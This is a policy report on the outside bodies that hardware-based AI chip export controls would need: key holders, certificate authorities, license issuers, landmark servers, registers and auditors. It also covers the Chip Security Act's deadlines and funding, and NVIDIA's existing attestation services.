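# Institutional infrastructure for hardware-enabled AI chip governance: lead times, costs and operators

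## What chip governance needs besides the chip

Hardware-enabled governance proposals aim to enforce rules on AI computing through features of the chips themselves. An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which is most of the work of training or running an AI model. The best known are Nvidia's data center GPUs (graphics processing units), and the largest AI developers run more than 100,000 of them together. A governance feature can report a chip's location or stop the chip from working without permission. Somebody has to receive the report or grant the permission, and published designs tend to describe who would do this in much less detail than they describe the chip.

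### Why export controls lead to the chip

Chips appeal to regulators because they are physical objects. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that data and algorithms can be copied freely, while a seller can withhold a chip from a buyer. Only a few companies can make advanced chips. High-end data center AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them leave the rest of the electronics trade largely unaffected.

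The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the U.S. Commerce Department agency that administers and enforces export controls, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The stated worry is that adversaries could use the chips for cyberattacks, biological weapons design or mass surveillance. Enforcement gets difficult after the first sale. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case involving 2,400 chips. A smuggler created a Malaysian shell company to buy the chips through a reseller, placed them in a Malaysian data center so that inspectors would find them there, and then sent them on to China. Creating a shell company takes hours or days and costs a few thousand dollars, but exposing one and adding it to the official blacklist can take investigators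 years.

According to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit trade, restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and Southeast Asian transshipment, among other routes. Export controls rely on officials being able to check who has a chip after the sale and to detect its diversion through a third country (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), but the controls don't provide the means to do either.

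Hardware-enabled mechanisms would supply some of what chip governance needs. These are features of a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the chip) or its security module that let someone verify or limit how or where the owner uses the chip. They are common in consumer electronics. Apple, for example, uses one to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones. Ansari's taxonomy lists 20 candidates for AI chips. Location verification and offline licensing are two of the most prominent in export control proposals.

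### The two mechanisms

Location verification sets an upper limit on the distance between a chip and known locations. In the ping-based version, a trusted machine called a landmark server sends the chip a short message, the chip returns a reply that only it can produce, and the server times the exchange. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives examples using measured network times. A signal between Osaka and Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts a chip in Tokyo no more than 933 kilometers from an Osaka server and makes a location in China implausible. From Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds, and the resulting limit of 4,848 kilometers rules out very little. A slow reply therefore gives an official a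 reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the chip is in China.

Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless it has a current license. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which each license is a small file that names one chip, carries a license number and grants an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The chip checks that the file comes from the regulator, names this chip and has a higher number than any license used before. It then adds the allowance to a meter, counts down as it works, and halts at zero until it finds another license. Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which lasts a little under eight days on a chip running nonstop at 1.5 billion cycles a second (an assumed speed). The licensing is "offline" because the owner can request the file by email and carry it to a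 chip that has no internet connection, whereas a ping needs a live network path.

Under location verification alone, a smuggled chip keeps working, and the regulator learns at most that something is wrong. Under licensing, the chip stops working once its license runs out. The Chip Security Act would require location checks but no means of disabling the chip. Senators were still considering the bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

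### How a chip proves its identity

Both mechanisms use public-key cryptography. A device generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. It can use the private key to compute a signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that signature, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key.

Suppose a server needs to check that it is connected to a particular chip, number 4471. It sends the chip a random number. The chip signs that number with its private key and returns the signature, which the server checks against the public key for chip 4471. The random number has to be new each time, because otherwise an impostor could record a valid reply and replay it later.

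The server must still verify that this public key belongs to chip 4471 and not to some other machine. It does this with a certificate, a short signed statement that the key belongs to that chip. The signature comes from a certificate authority, an organization that vouches for such pairings. The server can then check any number of chips while storing only the authority's public key. Authorities often vouch for other authorities in a chain, and the private key at the top is the root key. A thief who copied it could issue valid certificates for chips that do not exist, so organizations keep keys this important in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key and never releases it.

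In attestation, the chip signs a report on the state of its firmware along with the random number, so the exchange covers the chip's condition as well as its identity. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes attestation as an existing technology that lets a device show third parties that it is, for example, a real Nvidia chip with the latest security updates. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration of location checks that use attestation on Nvidia's H100.

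A valid signature shows only that someone used chip 4471's private key. In the obvious attack, which O'Gara and colleagues describe, an owner reads the key out of the chip, loads it onto a second chip in a permitted country, and has the second chip answer the landmark servers' pings. The servers cannot distinguish the second chip from the first.

### One chip from factory to data center

Chip 4471 needs a key pair and a certificate before it leaves the factory, so the first outside bodies it depends on, a certificate authority and a key holder, have to be working by then. The key holder physically guards the authority's root key and decides which people may use it. In Petrie's design, the manufacturer signs firmware with one key and the regulator signs licenses with another. Both keys need the same protection, because the theft of either would defeat the scheme.

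The manufacturer then sells the chip to a cloud company in Malaysia. A register keeper has to record the chip's identity, owner and intended location. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS collect much of this by requiring notice of each export, re-export and change of ownership. The record would most easily become outdated when the chip is resold. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), therefore recommends that a single entity know each chip's intended location even if the chip changes owners several times.

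Once the buyer installs the chip, a landmark operator starts timing its replies to pings. The operator has to rent or buy servers in suitable places, keep intruders out of them, and get some cooperation from the data center, since ordinary firewalls block unexpected pings. IAPS leaves open who this operator should be and names the chip manufacturers and BIS as candidates. CSET prefers a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest.

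If the chip also runs licensing firmware, a license issuer must decide whether the owner qualifies and sign a new license file before the old allowance runs out. Petrie does not name an issuer but argues that it should probably not be the manufacturer, which has commercial reasons not to refuse customers. The manufacturer's servers could still deliver licenses that someone else has approved.

An attacker may extract a chip's private key or take over a landmark server, or a researcher may find a vulnerability in the firmware. A revocation authority then has to withdraw trust from the affected key, server or firmware version and notify every machine that still relies on it.

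The last body is the auditor, who inspects sites in person. The Malaysian smuggling case shows the limit of a single visit, since those chips were in the data center when the inspectors needed to see them. Pings can cover the days between visits, while inspectors can find problems that pings cannot, such as an opened casing or an empty rack. CSET recommends combining the two, with inspections to follow up leads from the pings. Outside auditors would need accreditation, meaning formal recognition that they are competent and independent, and Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that no accreditation system for them exists yet.

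The two mechanisms do not need the same set of bodies.

| Outside body | Its job | Location verification | Offline licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key holder | Guards the most important private keys | Needed | Needed, also for the key that signs licenses |
| Certificate authority | Vouches for each chip's public key | Needed | Needed only if the issuer asks for attestation |
| License issuer | Approves owners and signs licenses | Not needed | Needed |
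| Landmark operator | Runs the servers that time replies | Needed | Not needed |
| Register keeper | Records each chip's identity, owner and intended location | Needed to notice a missing or misplaced chip, though not to time a reply | Needed, at least as a list of chips and approved owners |
| Revocation authority | Withdraws trust from keys, certificates, licenses and servers | Needed | Needed for leaked keys and faulty firmware; for a single chip, the issuer can decline to renew |
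| Auditor | Inspects sites | Needed to follow up suspicious results | Needed to look for tampering and absent chips |

The least obvious entry is the certificate authority under licensing. A chip can check a license with only its own identity number and the regulator's public key. But the regulator also wants to know that the chip runs the licensing firmware and that the owner is using up licenses rather than stockpiling them. Petrie proposes attestation for both, which requires certificates. In practice, licensing at any serious level of security needs a license issuer and nearly everything that location verification needs except the landmark servers.

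### Scale, lead time and cost

This report estimates the size of these jobs using an invented example fleet of 1,000,000 controlled chips at 1,000 data centers in 40 countries. The numbers are round for convenience. The example fleet averages 1,000 chips per site and 25 sites per country, but real fleets are far more uneven, and some single sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips. NVIDIA said on November 30, 2026 that Fleet Intelligence, its tool for customers to verify the identity and location of their chips, covered over 100,000 GPUs, about a tenth of the example fleet.

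If each chip pinged once a day, the fleet would send about 12 pings a second. If every chip ran nonstop at the speed assumed above, about 130,000 licenses the size of Petrie's sample would run out each day. Computers can easily handle both the pings and the licensing, provided somebody has already decided which owners qualify. But inspecting each site once a year would take 1,000 visits, or four every working day, by people who can recognize a tampered chip and have permission to enter buildings in 40 countries.

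Lead time runs from the decision to build something until it works at the required scale, so a trial with a hundred chips does not end the lead time of a service meant for a million. Set-up cost is what a body spends on servers, software, secure rooms and recruitment before it can start. Running cost recurs for as long as the chips stay in use, and it can soon exceed set-up cost even for simple equipment. IAPS tentatively estimates that a landmark server costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 for each year after that. The gap should be wider for bodies that consist mostly of staff, such as auditors.

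Firmware has a short lead time because few people have to agree on it. Petrie roughly estimates three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, on chips that already have the necessary security features, and a manufacturer can send the firmware to chips it has already sold. A license issuer needs legal powers, a budget, staff, secure premises and rules for deciding who qualifies, and finishing the firmware doesn't speed up any of these. Some steps also depend on others. Aarne observes that governments cannot mandate attestation, or make agreements about it, without precise standards, which are still missing. Until those standards exist, an auditor has little to audit against.

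Releasing the firmware early has very different consequences for the two mechanisms. A chip with location firmware but no landmark servers keeps computing, and nobody times its replies. Licensing firmware without a working issuer would halt every chip that ran it, including those of lawful owners. Petrie's version could not even ship before a regulator was in place, because the firmware file contains the regulator's public key. The regulator has to generate the key pair and have somewhere safe to keep the private key before the manufacturer can sign the final version.

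## Legal authority, rules and money

A public body that takes on any of these jobs first needs legal authority, and usually a published rule setting out what exporters must do. It also needs money from Congress before it can sign contracts or hire staff. Some of these steps can overlap, since BIS can draft a rule while Congress debates a budget. The Chip Security Act is the most useful example of these steps because it has several dated drafts and a federal cost estimate.

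### What BIS can require without a new law

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Exporters already need an export license from BIS to send advanced AI chips to many countries. This license covers a sale or shipment and is separate from the signed file that keeps a chip running under offline licensing.

BIS can refuse an export license. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), notes that current law contains no presumption of approval. The estimate therefore treats a requirement for chip security features as one more condition on a license that exporters need anyway. On that reading, BIS could start now by approving licenses only for exporters that agree to location checks. But it could do so only for sales that need a license, because other sales involve no application to which it could attach a condition.

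BIS can also make rules unusually fast. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 16 significant rules it examined had taken about four years on average. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act exempts export control rules from this notice-and-comment procedure and from most court review. BIS therefore often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect first and may change later in response to comments.

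In November 2026, BIS used a rule to restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), BIS announced the rule on November 16 and put it into force three days later. Data centers already above the new limit have until February 17, 2027 to comply. The time from announcement to full effect is 93 days, not counting drafting time. Data centers comply by applying for a license, which requires no new infrastructure. BIS could publish a rule on landmark servers just as quickly, but nobody could comply until the servers were running.

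### How the deadlines grew

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would have given the Secretary of Commerce 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. Export license holders would have had to report credible signs of diversion or tampering from the same date. The Secretary would then have had until a year after enactment to assess further mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. The Office of Senator Cotton, who sponsored the Senate version, explained that this longer timeline allowed for the years companies need to develop a new generation of chips.

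A draft amendment dated August 29, 2025 allowed one year, instead of 180 days, for the first two duties (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill on March 26, 2026. The week before, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. The indictment added urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main deadlines from the committee's text. In June, Huizenga offered a similar version as an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

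| Duty of the Secretary of Commerce | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a first security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | 1 year | 1 year |
| Require reports of diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year, but optional |
| Assess further mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |
| Require further mechanisms | Within 2 years of the assessment, if the Secretary finds them appropriate | Same period, but optional | Same period, but optional |
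| Latest date for further mechanisms | About 3 years after enactment | About 4 years | About 4 years |

The duties became weaker as the deadlines grew. Under the May 2025 bill, the Secretary "shall" require any further mechanism that the Secretary has found appropriate, but both 2026 versions change "shall" to "may". The original bill also ordered a study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, which could have covered offline licensing. The June amendment drops that topic from the study.

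The June amendment also adds steps before the one-year deadline. Commerce must tell Congress within 210 days which mechanisms it plans to propose, and must publish a proposed rule within 270. That leaves 95 days for the public to comment and for officials to write the final version. The Act would slow BIS down in this respect, because BIS can skip the proposed rule and public feedback when it acts under its existing powers. The amendment preserves that exemption, which is in section 1762, but separately orders Commerce to take both steps.

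### What the amendment allows and leaves out

Commerce could choose among four kinds of mechanism under the June amendment. The first is a periodic audit or inventory at the site where the chips are supposed to be. The second is a periodic declaration that all the chips are accounted for, from a company headquartered in the United States or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable. The amendment calls this declaration an attestation, but it involves no cryptography in the chip. The third is ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server. The fourth is any other mechanism that the Secretary finds can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies.

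Commerce could therefore satisfy the Act with audits alone, which would require inspectors and a list of chips but no landmark servers and probably no certificate authority. Its choice of mechanism determines which outside bodies are needed, and Commerce doesn't have to announce that choice until day 210. An organization that waited until then to plan a landmark network would have 155 days before the requirement was due.

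The amendment neither directs nor forbids Commerce to require location verification that needs physical changes to hardware, or features that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or a geofence (which restricts a chip to a set area). A separate clause preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export control law, and a rule requiring offline licensing would have to rest on those older powers. Chipmakers would probably object that Congress had considered kill switches and chosen not to order them.

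The requirements would cover only chips abroad that companies design or market for data centers, and would exclude central processing units and most network switch chips. The amendment does not direct Commerce to apply the mechanism requirements to companies that manufacture chips without designing them, although Commerce could still demand information from them. The chip's designer would probably have to contract with the factory to do its part in location checks, such as installing keys and certificates.

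The Secretary could also waive any requirement after giving Congress 30 days' notice. A waiver would require findings that the mechanisms unduly burden U.S. competitiveness and conflict with national security interests, and that existing export control powers can't address competition from foreign chips. These conditions would be hard to meet, but the possibility of a waiver still adds risk for a private operator deciding whether to invest in servers.

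Neither the May 2025 bill nor the June amendment names an operator for any of these services or provides money for one. Both would let Commerce verify where exported chips are and keep a record of their locations and users. The amendment extends the duty to supply information for that record from license holders to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Keeping the record remains optional, which Rehman considers a mistake.

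### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act is now moving through Congress with the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so supporters of smaller bills often try to attach them to it. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report on the senator's website, said that the Act would be in the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate version of the bill.

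Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported on December 4 in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the final approval needed from senior lawmakers, and that leaders might release the text within days. Faisal describes the Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which fits the choice of mechanisms in the June amendment. The deadlines could still change before the final vote.

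If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026 and the June deadlines survived, Commerce would have to name its preferred mechanisms by July 29, 2027 and publish a proposed rule by September 27. The final rule and the first requirement would be due on December 31, 2027. Commerce would have until the end of 2028 to finish its first assessment of improvements, and until the end of 2030 to require any it chose.

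### Money and staff

The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to create enough extra work at BIS for ten full-time employees. At an average of $240,000 each per year, they would cost $12 million from 2026 through 2031, which BIS could spend only if Congress appropriated it. They would finish regulations, process export license applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. These tasks don't include running landmark servers, guarding keys or visiting data centers. For the example fleet, ten employees would cost $2.40 per chip per year, and there would be one employee for every 100 data centers.

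The estimate also leaves out most of what companies would spend. Because an exporter has no right to a license, the analysts don't count the cost of meeting new license conditions as a federal mandate. They do count what companies that need no license would spend answering Commerce's questions, and expect it to stay below the legal threshold of $214 million in 2026. The $12 million is therefore a reasonable figure for the paperwork at BIS, but it leaves out too much to be used as the price of a working verification system.

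Ten employees are a small addition even for BIS, which had roughly 500 to 600 staff in the mid-2020s. Congress gave the bureau $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026. The administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, nearly double the 2026 figure. An increase that large could pay for much more than the Act's paperwork, but BIS also has to enforce all other export controls.

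BIS would have to spend some of any new money on computer systems. In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described BIS analysts who relied heavily on web searches and spreadsheets for enforcement work. BIS may have improved its systems since then, but it would still need new software, and people to maintain it, to track a million chips through resales in 40 countries.

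The timing of the money is also a problem. The president normally sends Congress a budget about eight months before the fiscal year starts. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, the first regular budget that could include it would be the one for fiscal 2028, which begins on October 1, 2027, four days after the proposed rule would be due. If Congress were late with that budget, as it often is, it would probably pass a temporary measure that held BIS to the previous year's spending and generally barred new activities. BIS could start earlier by using fiscal 2027 money or moving staff from other work.

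Hiring and buying come after that. Federal agencies took about 100 days on average to hire someone in fiscal 2023, against a target of 80, according to the Office of Personnel Management. At that pace, if BIS began recruiting an employee on October 1, 2027, that person would start work around January 9, 2028, just after the first requirement took effect. Jobs that need a security clearance can take longer to fill.

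Contract times vary far more. In 2018 GAO examined 129 Defense Department weapon systems contracts and found that the time from inviting bids to signing ranged from under a month to more than four years. The comparison is loose because weapon systems are much more complicated than rented servers. BIS could probably rent ordinary servers toward the fast end of that range, particularly through an existing government contract. A secure site for signing keys, or a network of inspectors in 40 countries, would be a much less routine purchase.

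### Too short or too long

Chip companies have argued that Congress is moving too fast. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the proposed on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". He warned that rushing complex and costly features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. Foreign buyers who suspect that a chip contains a hidden control may buy from someone else, and a hurried design is more likely to contain a flaw that an attacker can use.

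Later events have weakened the claim of infeasibility. Neuffer issued the statement three weeks before the committee approved its text, which allows an audit in place of an on-chip mechanism. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, has since said Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could implement the measures. According to Newsroom America, the staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

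Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence than a supporter's memory of a private conversation. On November 30, 2026, it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, its location and identity tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia would be unlikely to require this if it thought the tool could not work. But Nvidia is the largest seller of these chips and has had time to develop such a tool. A smaller chip designer might need most of the year, and governments cannot yet rely on a tool that Nvidia runs for its own customers as a check.

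The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill but accepts that a smuggler can fool location checks in software or firmware more easily than checks in tamper-proof hardware. The hardware checks, however, would probably need much more research. The paper argues that pings using security features already in the chips would still be a cheap deterrent, especially at large data centers, where a smuggler would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips. That supports the May 2025 bill's approach of setting a short deadline for a simple first version and a longer one for hardware.

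Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, complains that the deadlines are too late, the opposite of the industry's complaint. Basic mechanisms might not be compulsory until December 2027 and improved ones until about four years after enactment, and Rehman expects AI to become dangerous before then. Because the deadlines are only upper limits, Rehman wants Americans to press Commerce to act well before them. BIS's November rule suggests that Commerce could do so if it wanted to. Rehman also assumes that industry pressure, mainly from the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines. The association's March statement can't have been the cause, since the August 2025 draft already allowed a year, but earlier lobbying may have been.

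Both sides argue mainly about how soon a chip can carry the feature. A year looks like enough for Nvidia, and six months might have been. A year is tight for the outside bodies, because Commerce may spend the first seven months choosing a mechanism and the regular budget may provide no money until the tenth month. A shorter deadline would not by itself speed up either step. It would more likely push Commerce toward audits and company declarations, which it can require without first building a landmark network. If lawmakers want pings by the end of 2027, they would do better to name the operator in the bill and fund that operator from the start.

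## Keys and certificates: proving which chip is answering

Issuing certificates is the first outside service that has to work, because a chip should have its identity before it leaves the factory. The cryptography is decades old and the computers are cheap. Most of the time and money goes into guarding a few keys and persuading other organizations to rely on them.

### How a chip gets its identity

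A chip can generate its own key pair, and the factory then reads out only the public key. O'Gara and colleagues suggest generating the pair in a dedicated security module. Alternatively, a machine at the factory creates a secret and writes it permanently into the chip, usually by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon. This suits a fast production line, but a copy of the secret exists outside the chip, if only briefly. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on processors that run programs in a protected area, assumes that the vendor knows each processor's attestation key or the secret behind it. Anyone who stole the vendor's copies could impersonate chips without touching them. A regulator would therefore want to know how the designer makes the keys and whether it destroys every copy.

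Secure programming adds to the price of a chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon, who calculated in 2020 that adding location tracking in isolated secure rooms at a subcontractor would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller to $5, so Infineon relied instead on an identity key that it puts into each chip at the factory. An extra $3 is too much on a $2 part but matters little on an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Even at $30 a chip, secure programming of the example fleet would cost $30 million, about 0.1% of the chips' price at $30,000 each.

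The factory also needs a certificate authority that can sign a certificate for each new chip. A designer would want to keep its root key away from the production line, so it creates lower-ranking authorities to do the daily signing. NVIDIA's (2026) documentation for its network switch trays describes a root key in a central service, an intermediate authority at headquarters, and provisioning authorities at the manufacturing sites that certify individual devices. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four provisioning authorities for one model of tray. If someone stole one provisioning authority's key, NVIDIA could withdraw trust from that authority and the devices it had certified without affecting the others.

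*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the H100's security features, describes a chain of five certificates for NVIDIA's GPUs. The bottom two are for keys that belong to the individual GPU. The device identity key is fused into the hardware and never changes. The attestation key also depends on the firmware. When the GPU starts, it derives this key from a fused secret and hashes of its firmware (short fingerprints that change if the firmware changes). The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. A provisioning authority signs the identity key's certificate, an authority for that GPU model signs the provisioning authority's, and NVIDIA's root signs the model authority's.

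### How a server checks the chain

The procedure below follows *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and adds a register look-up. NVIDIA's customers mostly want to know that a GPU is genuine, but a regulator also needs to know which GPU it is.

1. Collect the certificates from the chip and its driver software. Discard the root certificate that they supply and use the server's own stored copy.
2. Start with the device identity certificate and work up to the root, checking each signature with the public key in the next certificate up. Ask the designer's status service whether it has revoked any of them.
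3. Look up the device identity in the register and confirm that it belongs to chip 4471.
4. Send the chip a new random number and ask for an attestation report.
5. Confirm that the report contains that number and that the chip's attestation key signed it.
6. Read the firmware and driver versions from the report. Download the designer's signed files of expected hashes for those versions and check the signatures on the files.
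7. Compare the hashes in the report (an NVIDIA GPU has 64 records for them) with the expected ones.
8. Accept the chip only if every check succeeds.

The substitution in step 1 matters because an attacker who controls the driver could otherwise supply a complete false chain, with valid signatures throughout, ending in the attacker's own root. The check is therefore only as reliable as the way the server obtained its copy of the real root certificate.

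A landmark server should finish the certificate look-ups before it starts timing the chip. Every extra millisecond in a round trip adds 100 kilometers to the distance limit, and a query to a distant status service could easily take 50 milliseconds. The server can check the certificate chain once, store the result for a day, and then time only a short signed reply.

The procedure can't detect an extracted key. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from current secure-computing platforms, which let them forge reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine. The paper proposes having a neutral company host the machine, but a regulator doesn't have that option when the suspect owns the chip. The attack works through a server's ordinary memory modules, so an attacker would need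 another method for a data center GPU, which has its memory inside its own package. Even so, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well the H100 protects its private key.

### What NVIDIA already runs

NVIDIA offers three online services that cover most of these steps. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service checks a GPU's report and returns a signed result. A second service supplies the files of expected hashes, and a third reports whether NVIDIA has revoked a certificate.

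NVIDIA's attestation service opened on July 29, 2023 with support for the H100, according to the company's *Releases*. A stable version for checking several GPUs together followed on October 22, 2024, and support for the next generation of chips, Blackwell, on January 29, 2025. NVIDIA took 15 months to go from single GPUs to a stable service for whole servers, even though it had designed the chips, written the firmware and held the root key. The company might have moved faster under a legal deadline, but this is the best available record of how long such a service takes to mature.

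Fleet Intelligence, the tool that NVIDIA now requires of cloud companies abroad, relies on the attestation service. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported its general release in May 2026. The tool is free. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the tool checks each GPU's integrity daily or on demand. At its release, it offered attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. It could monitor the temperature and faults of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but couldn't attest them, even though the underlying service had supported the H100 for almost three years. NVIDIA could probably close that gap with software changes. Chips older than Hopper are a harder problem because NVIDIA's release history lists no support for them.

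The results go to the chip's owner, so a regulator that wanted to rely on these services would need its own feed. NVIDIA also decides what counts as a pass and can change the criteria. Until December 2024, a GPU running certain pre-release drivers passed by default, and since then it has failed unless the customer opts in. That change was sensible, but a regulator whose penalties depended on the result would want notice of such changes and perhaps a veto.

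Running the checks elsewhere removes only part of this dependence. Customers of Intel's attestation service can check NVIDIA GPUs with software on a local machine, but that software still gets the expected hashes and the certificate status from NVIDIA. A regulator could keep copies of the hashes, but it would still need a source of current certificate status.

A regulator also cannot always add its own certificates to the hardware. NVIDIA does not support other organizations' attestation certificates on its external roots of trust, which are separate security chips that help a system start safely. Its ConnectX-9 network card has spare slots where customers can install their own certificate chains, according to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. NVIDIA can evidently build such slots, so a regulator could ask for them on future GPUs.

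Finally, the services don't establish where a chip is, so another party has to. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation requires trust in the company's keys and gives no information about the machine's location. Among other designers, Intel and AMD run certificate services for their server processors, but a small company selling its first AI chip may have little more than a serial number to identify it.

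### Why the license key is more dangerous

Each chip uses its own identity key to prove to a server which chip it is, and the regulator uses a single license key to sign the licenses that all chips check. Theft of the license key would therefore be much more serious than theft of one chip's identity key, because the thief could forge licenses for every chip instead of impersonating just one.

A thief who extracts one chip's identity key can impersonate only that chip. Hiding a thousand smuggled chips this way takes a thousand extractions, and each impostor must still answer pings, which leaves a trail for investigators. The authority can withdraw the stolen key's certificate without affecting other chips. It is more serious if someone steals a provisioning authority's key, because the thief could then certify chips that don't exist, but a server that checks the register would find no record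 of them.

Anyone who steals the license key can write unlimited licenses for any chip that trusts it. Chips check these licenses without an internet connection, so the regulator might never find out. The thief could also sabotage lawful owners. License numbers in Petrie's design can only go up, so a chip that received a forged license with the highest possible number would reject every genuine one from then on.

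Repair is also much harder. When the regulator's public key is built into the firmware, replacing the license key requires new firmware on a million chips, and the owner of a smuggled chip has no reason to install it. Ansari describes another of Petrie's designs, which stores the public keys in permanent memory on the chip, where neither an attacker nor the regulator can alter them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips. A leaked license key could have the same result if the chips had no other way to recognize a genuine license.

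Daily use adds to the license key's exposure. An authority might take its root key out of the vault only four times a year, but the license key would have to sign about 130,000 licenses every day for the example fleet, so it would have to stay in a working computer system around the clock. Longer-lasting licenses would let the regulator sign in a few supervised batches, but a smuggled chip could then run longer before its license expired.

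Petrie suggests that chips accept a license only if several regulators have signed it, for example two-thirds of an approved group. Stealing one regulator's signing key would then not be enough to forge a license. However, every regulator in the group would need its own secure rooms, equipment and staff, and a chip could halt if too many of them were slow to sign.

### What a new authority needs

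A government that wanted a certificate authority not owned by a chip designer would start by buying hardware security modules. Data center models generally cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so four at each of two sites would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. The second site lets the authority keep working after a fire at the first or its seizure. At least one module at each site should hold the root key and stay disconnected from any network, while the others do the routine signing.

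The authority creates its root key at a ceremony, a scripted event held in front of witnesses to convince everyone else that nobody kept a secret copy. Staff check the module's serial number and the seals on its packaging, confirm that the software is the version that outside experts reviewed, and tell the module to generate the key. They then make an encrypted backup for the other site and publish the public key.

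The best-known example comes from the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names such as example.com into numerical addresses. On June 16, 2010, staff in Culpeper, Virginia generated the key at the top of the system that protects DNS records from forgery. ICANN (2010), the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, reports that volunteers from more than ten countries took part. Anyone can download the script, the software and video from three cameras from IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 1* (2010). A chip authority could publish much the same material without weakening its security.

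No single person should be able to use the root key. The DNS root has seven crypto officers for each of its two sites, and at least three of them must be present before the module will sign anything. One way to arrange this is to split a secret *S*, such as the code that unlocks the module. The module picks two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and gives officer number *i* the value

*f(i)* = *S* + *ai* + *bi*²

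with all the arithmetic done modulo a large prime number. Any three values are enough to work out the curve and find *S*, which is *f*(0). Two values leave every possible *S* equally likely. In general, if any *k* of *n* officers can act, a thief has to corrupt *k* of them, and the authority loses access if *n* − *k* + 1 of them die, resign or lose their cards. For three of seven, those numbers are three and five. Raising *k* makes theft harder and accidental lockout easier.

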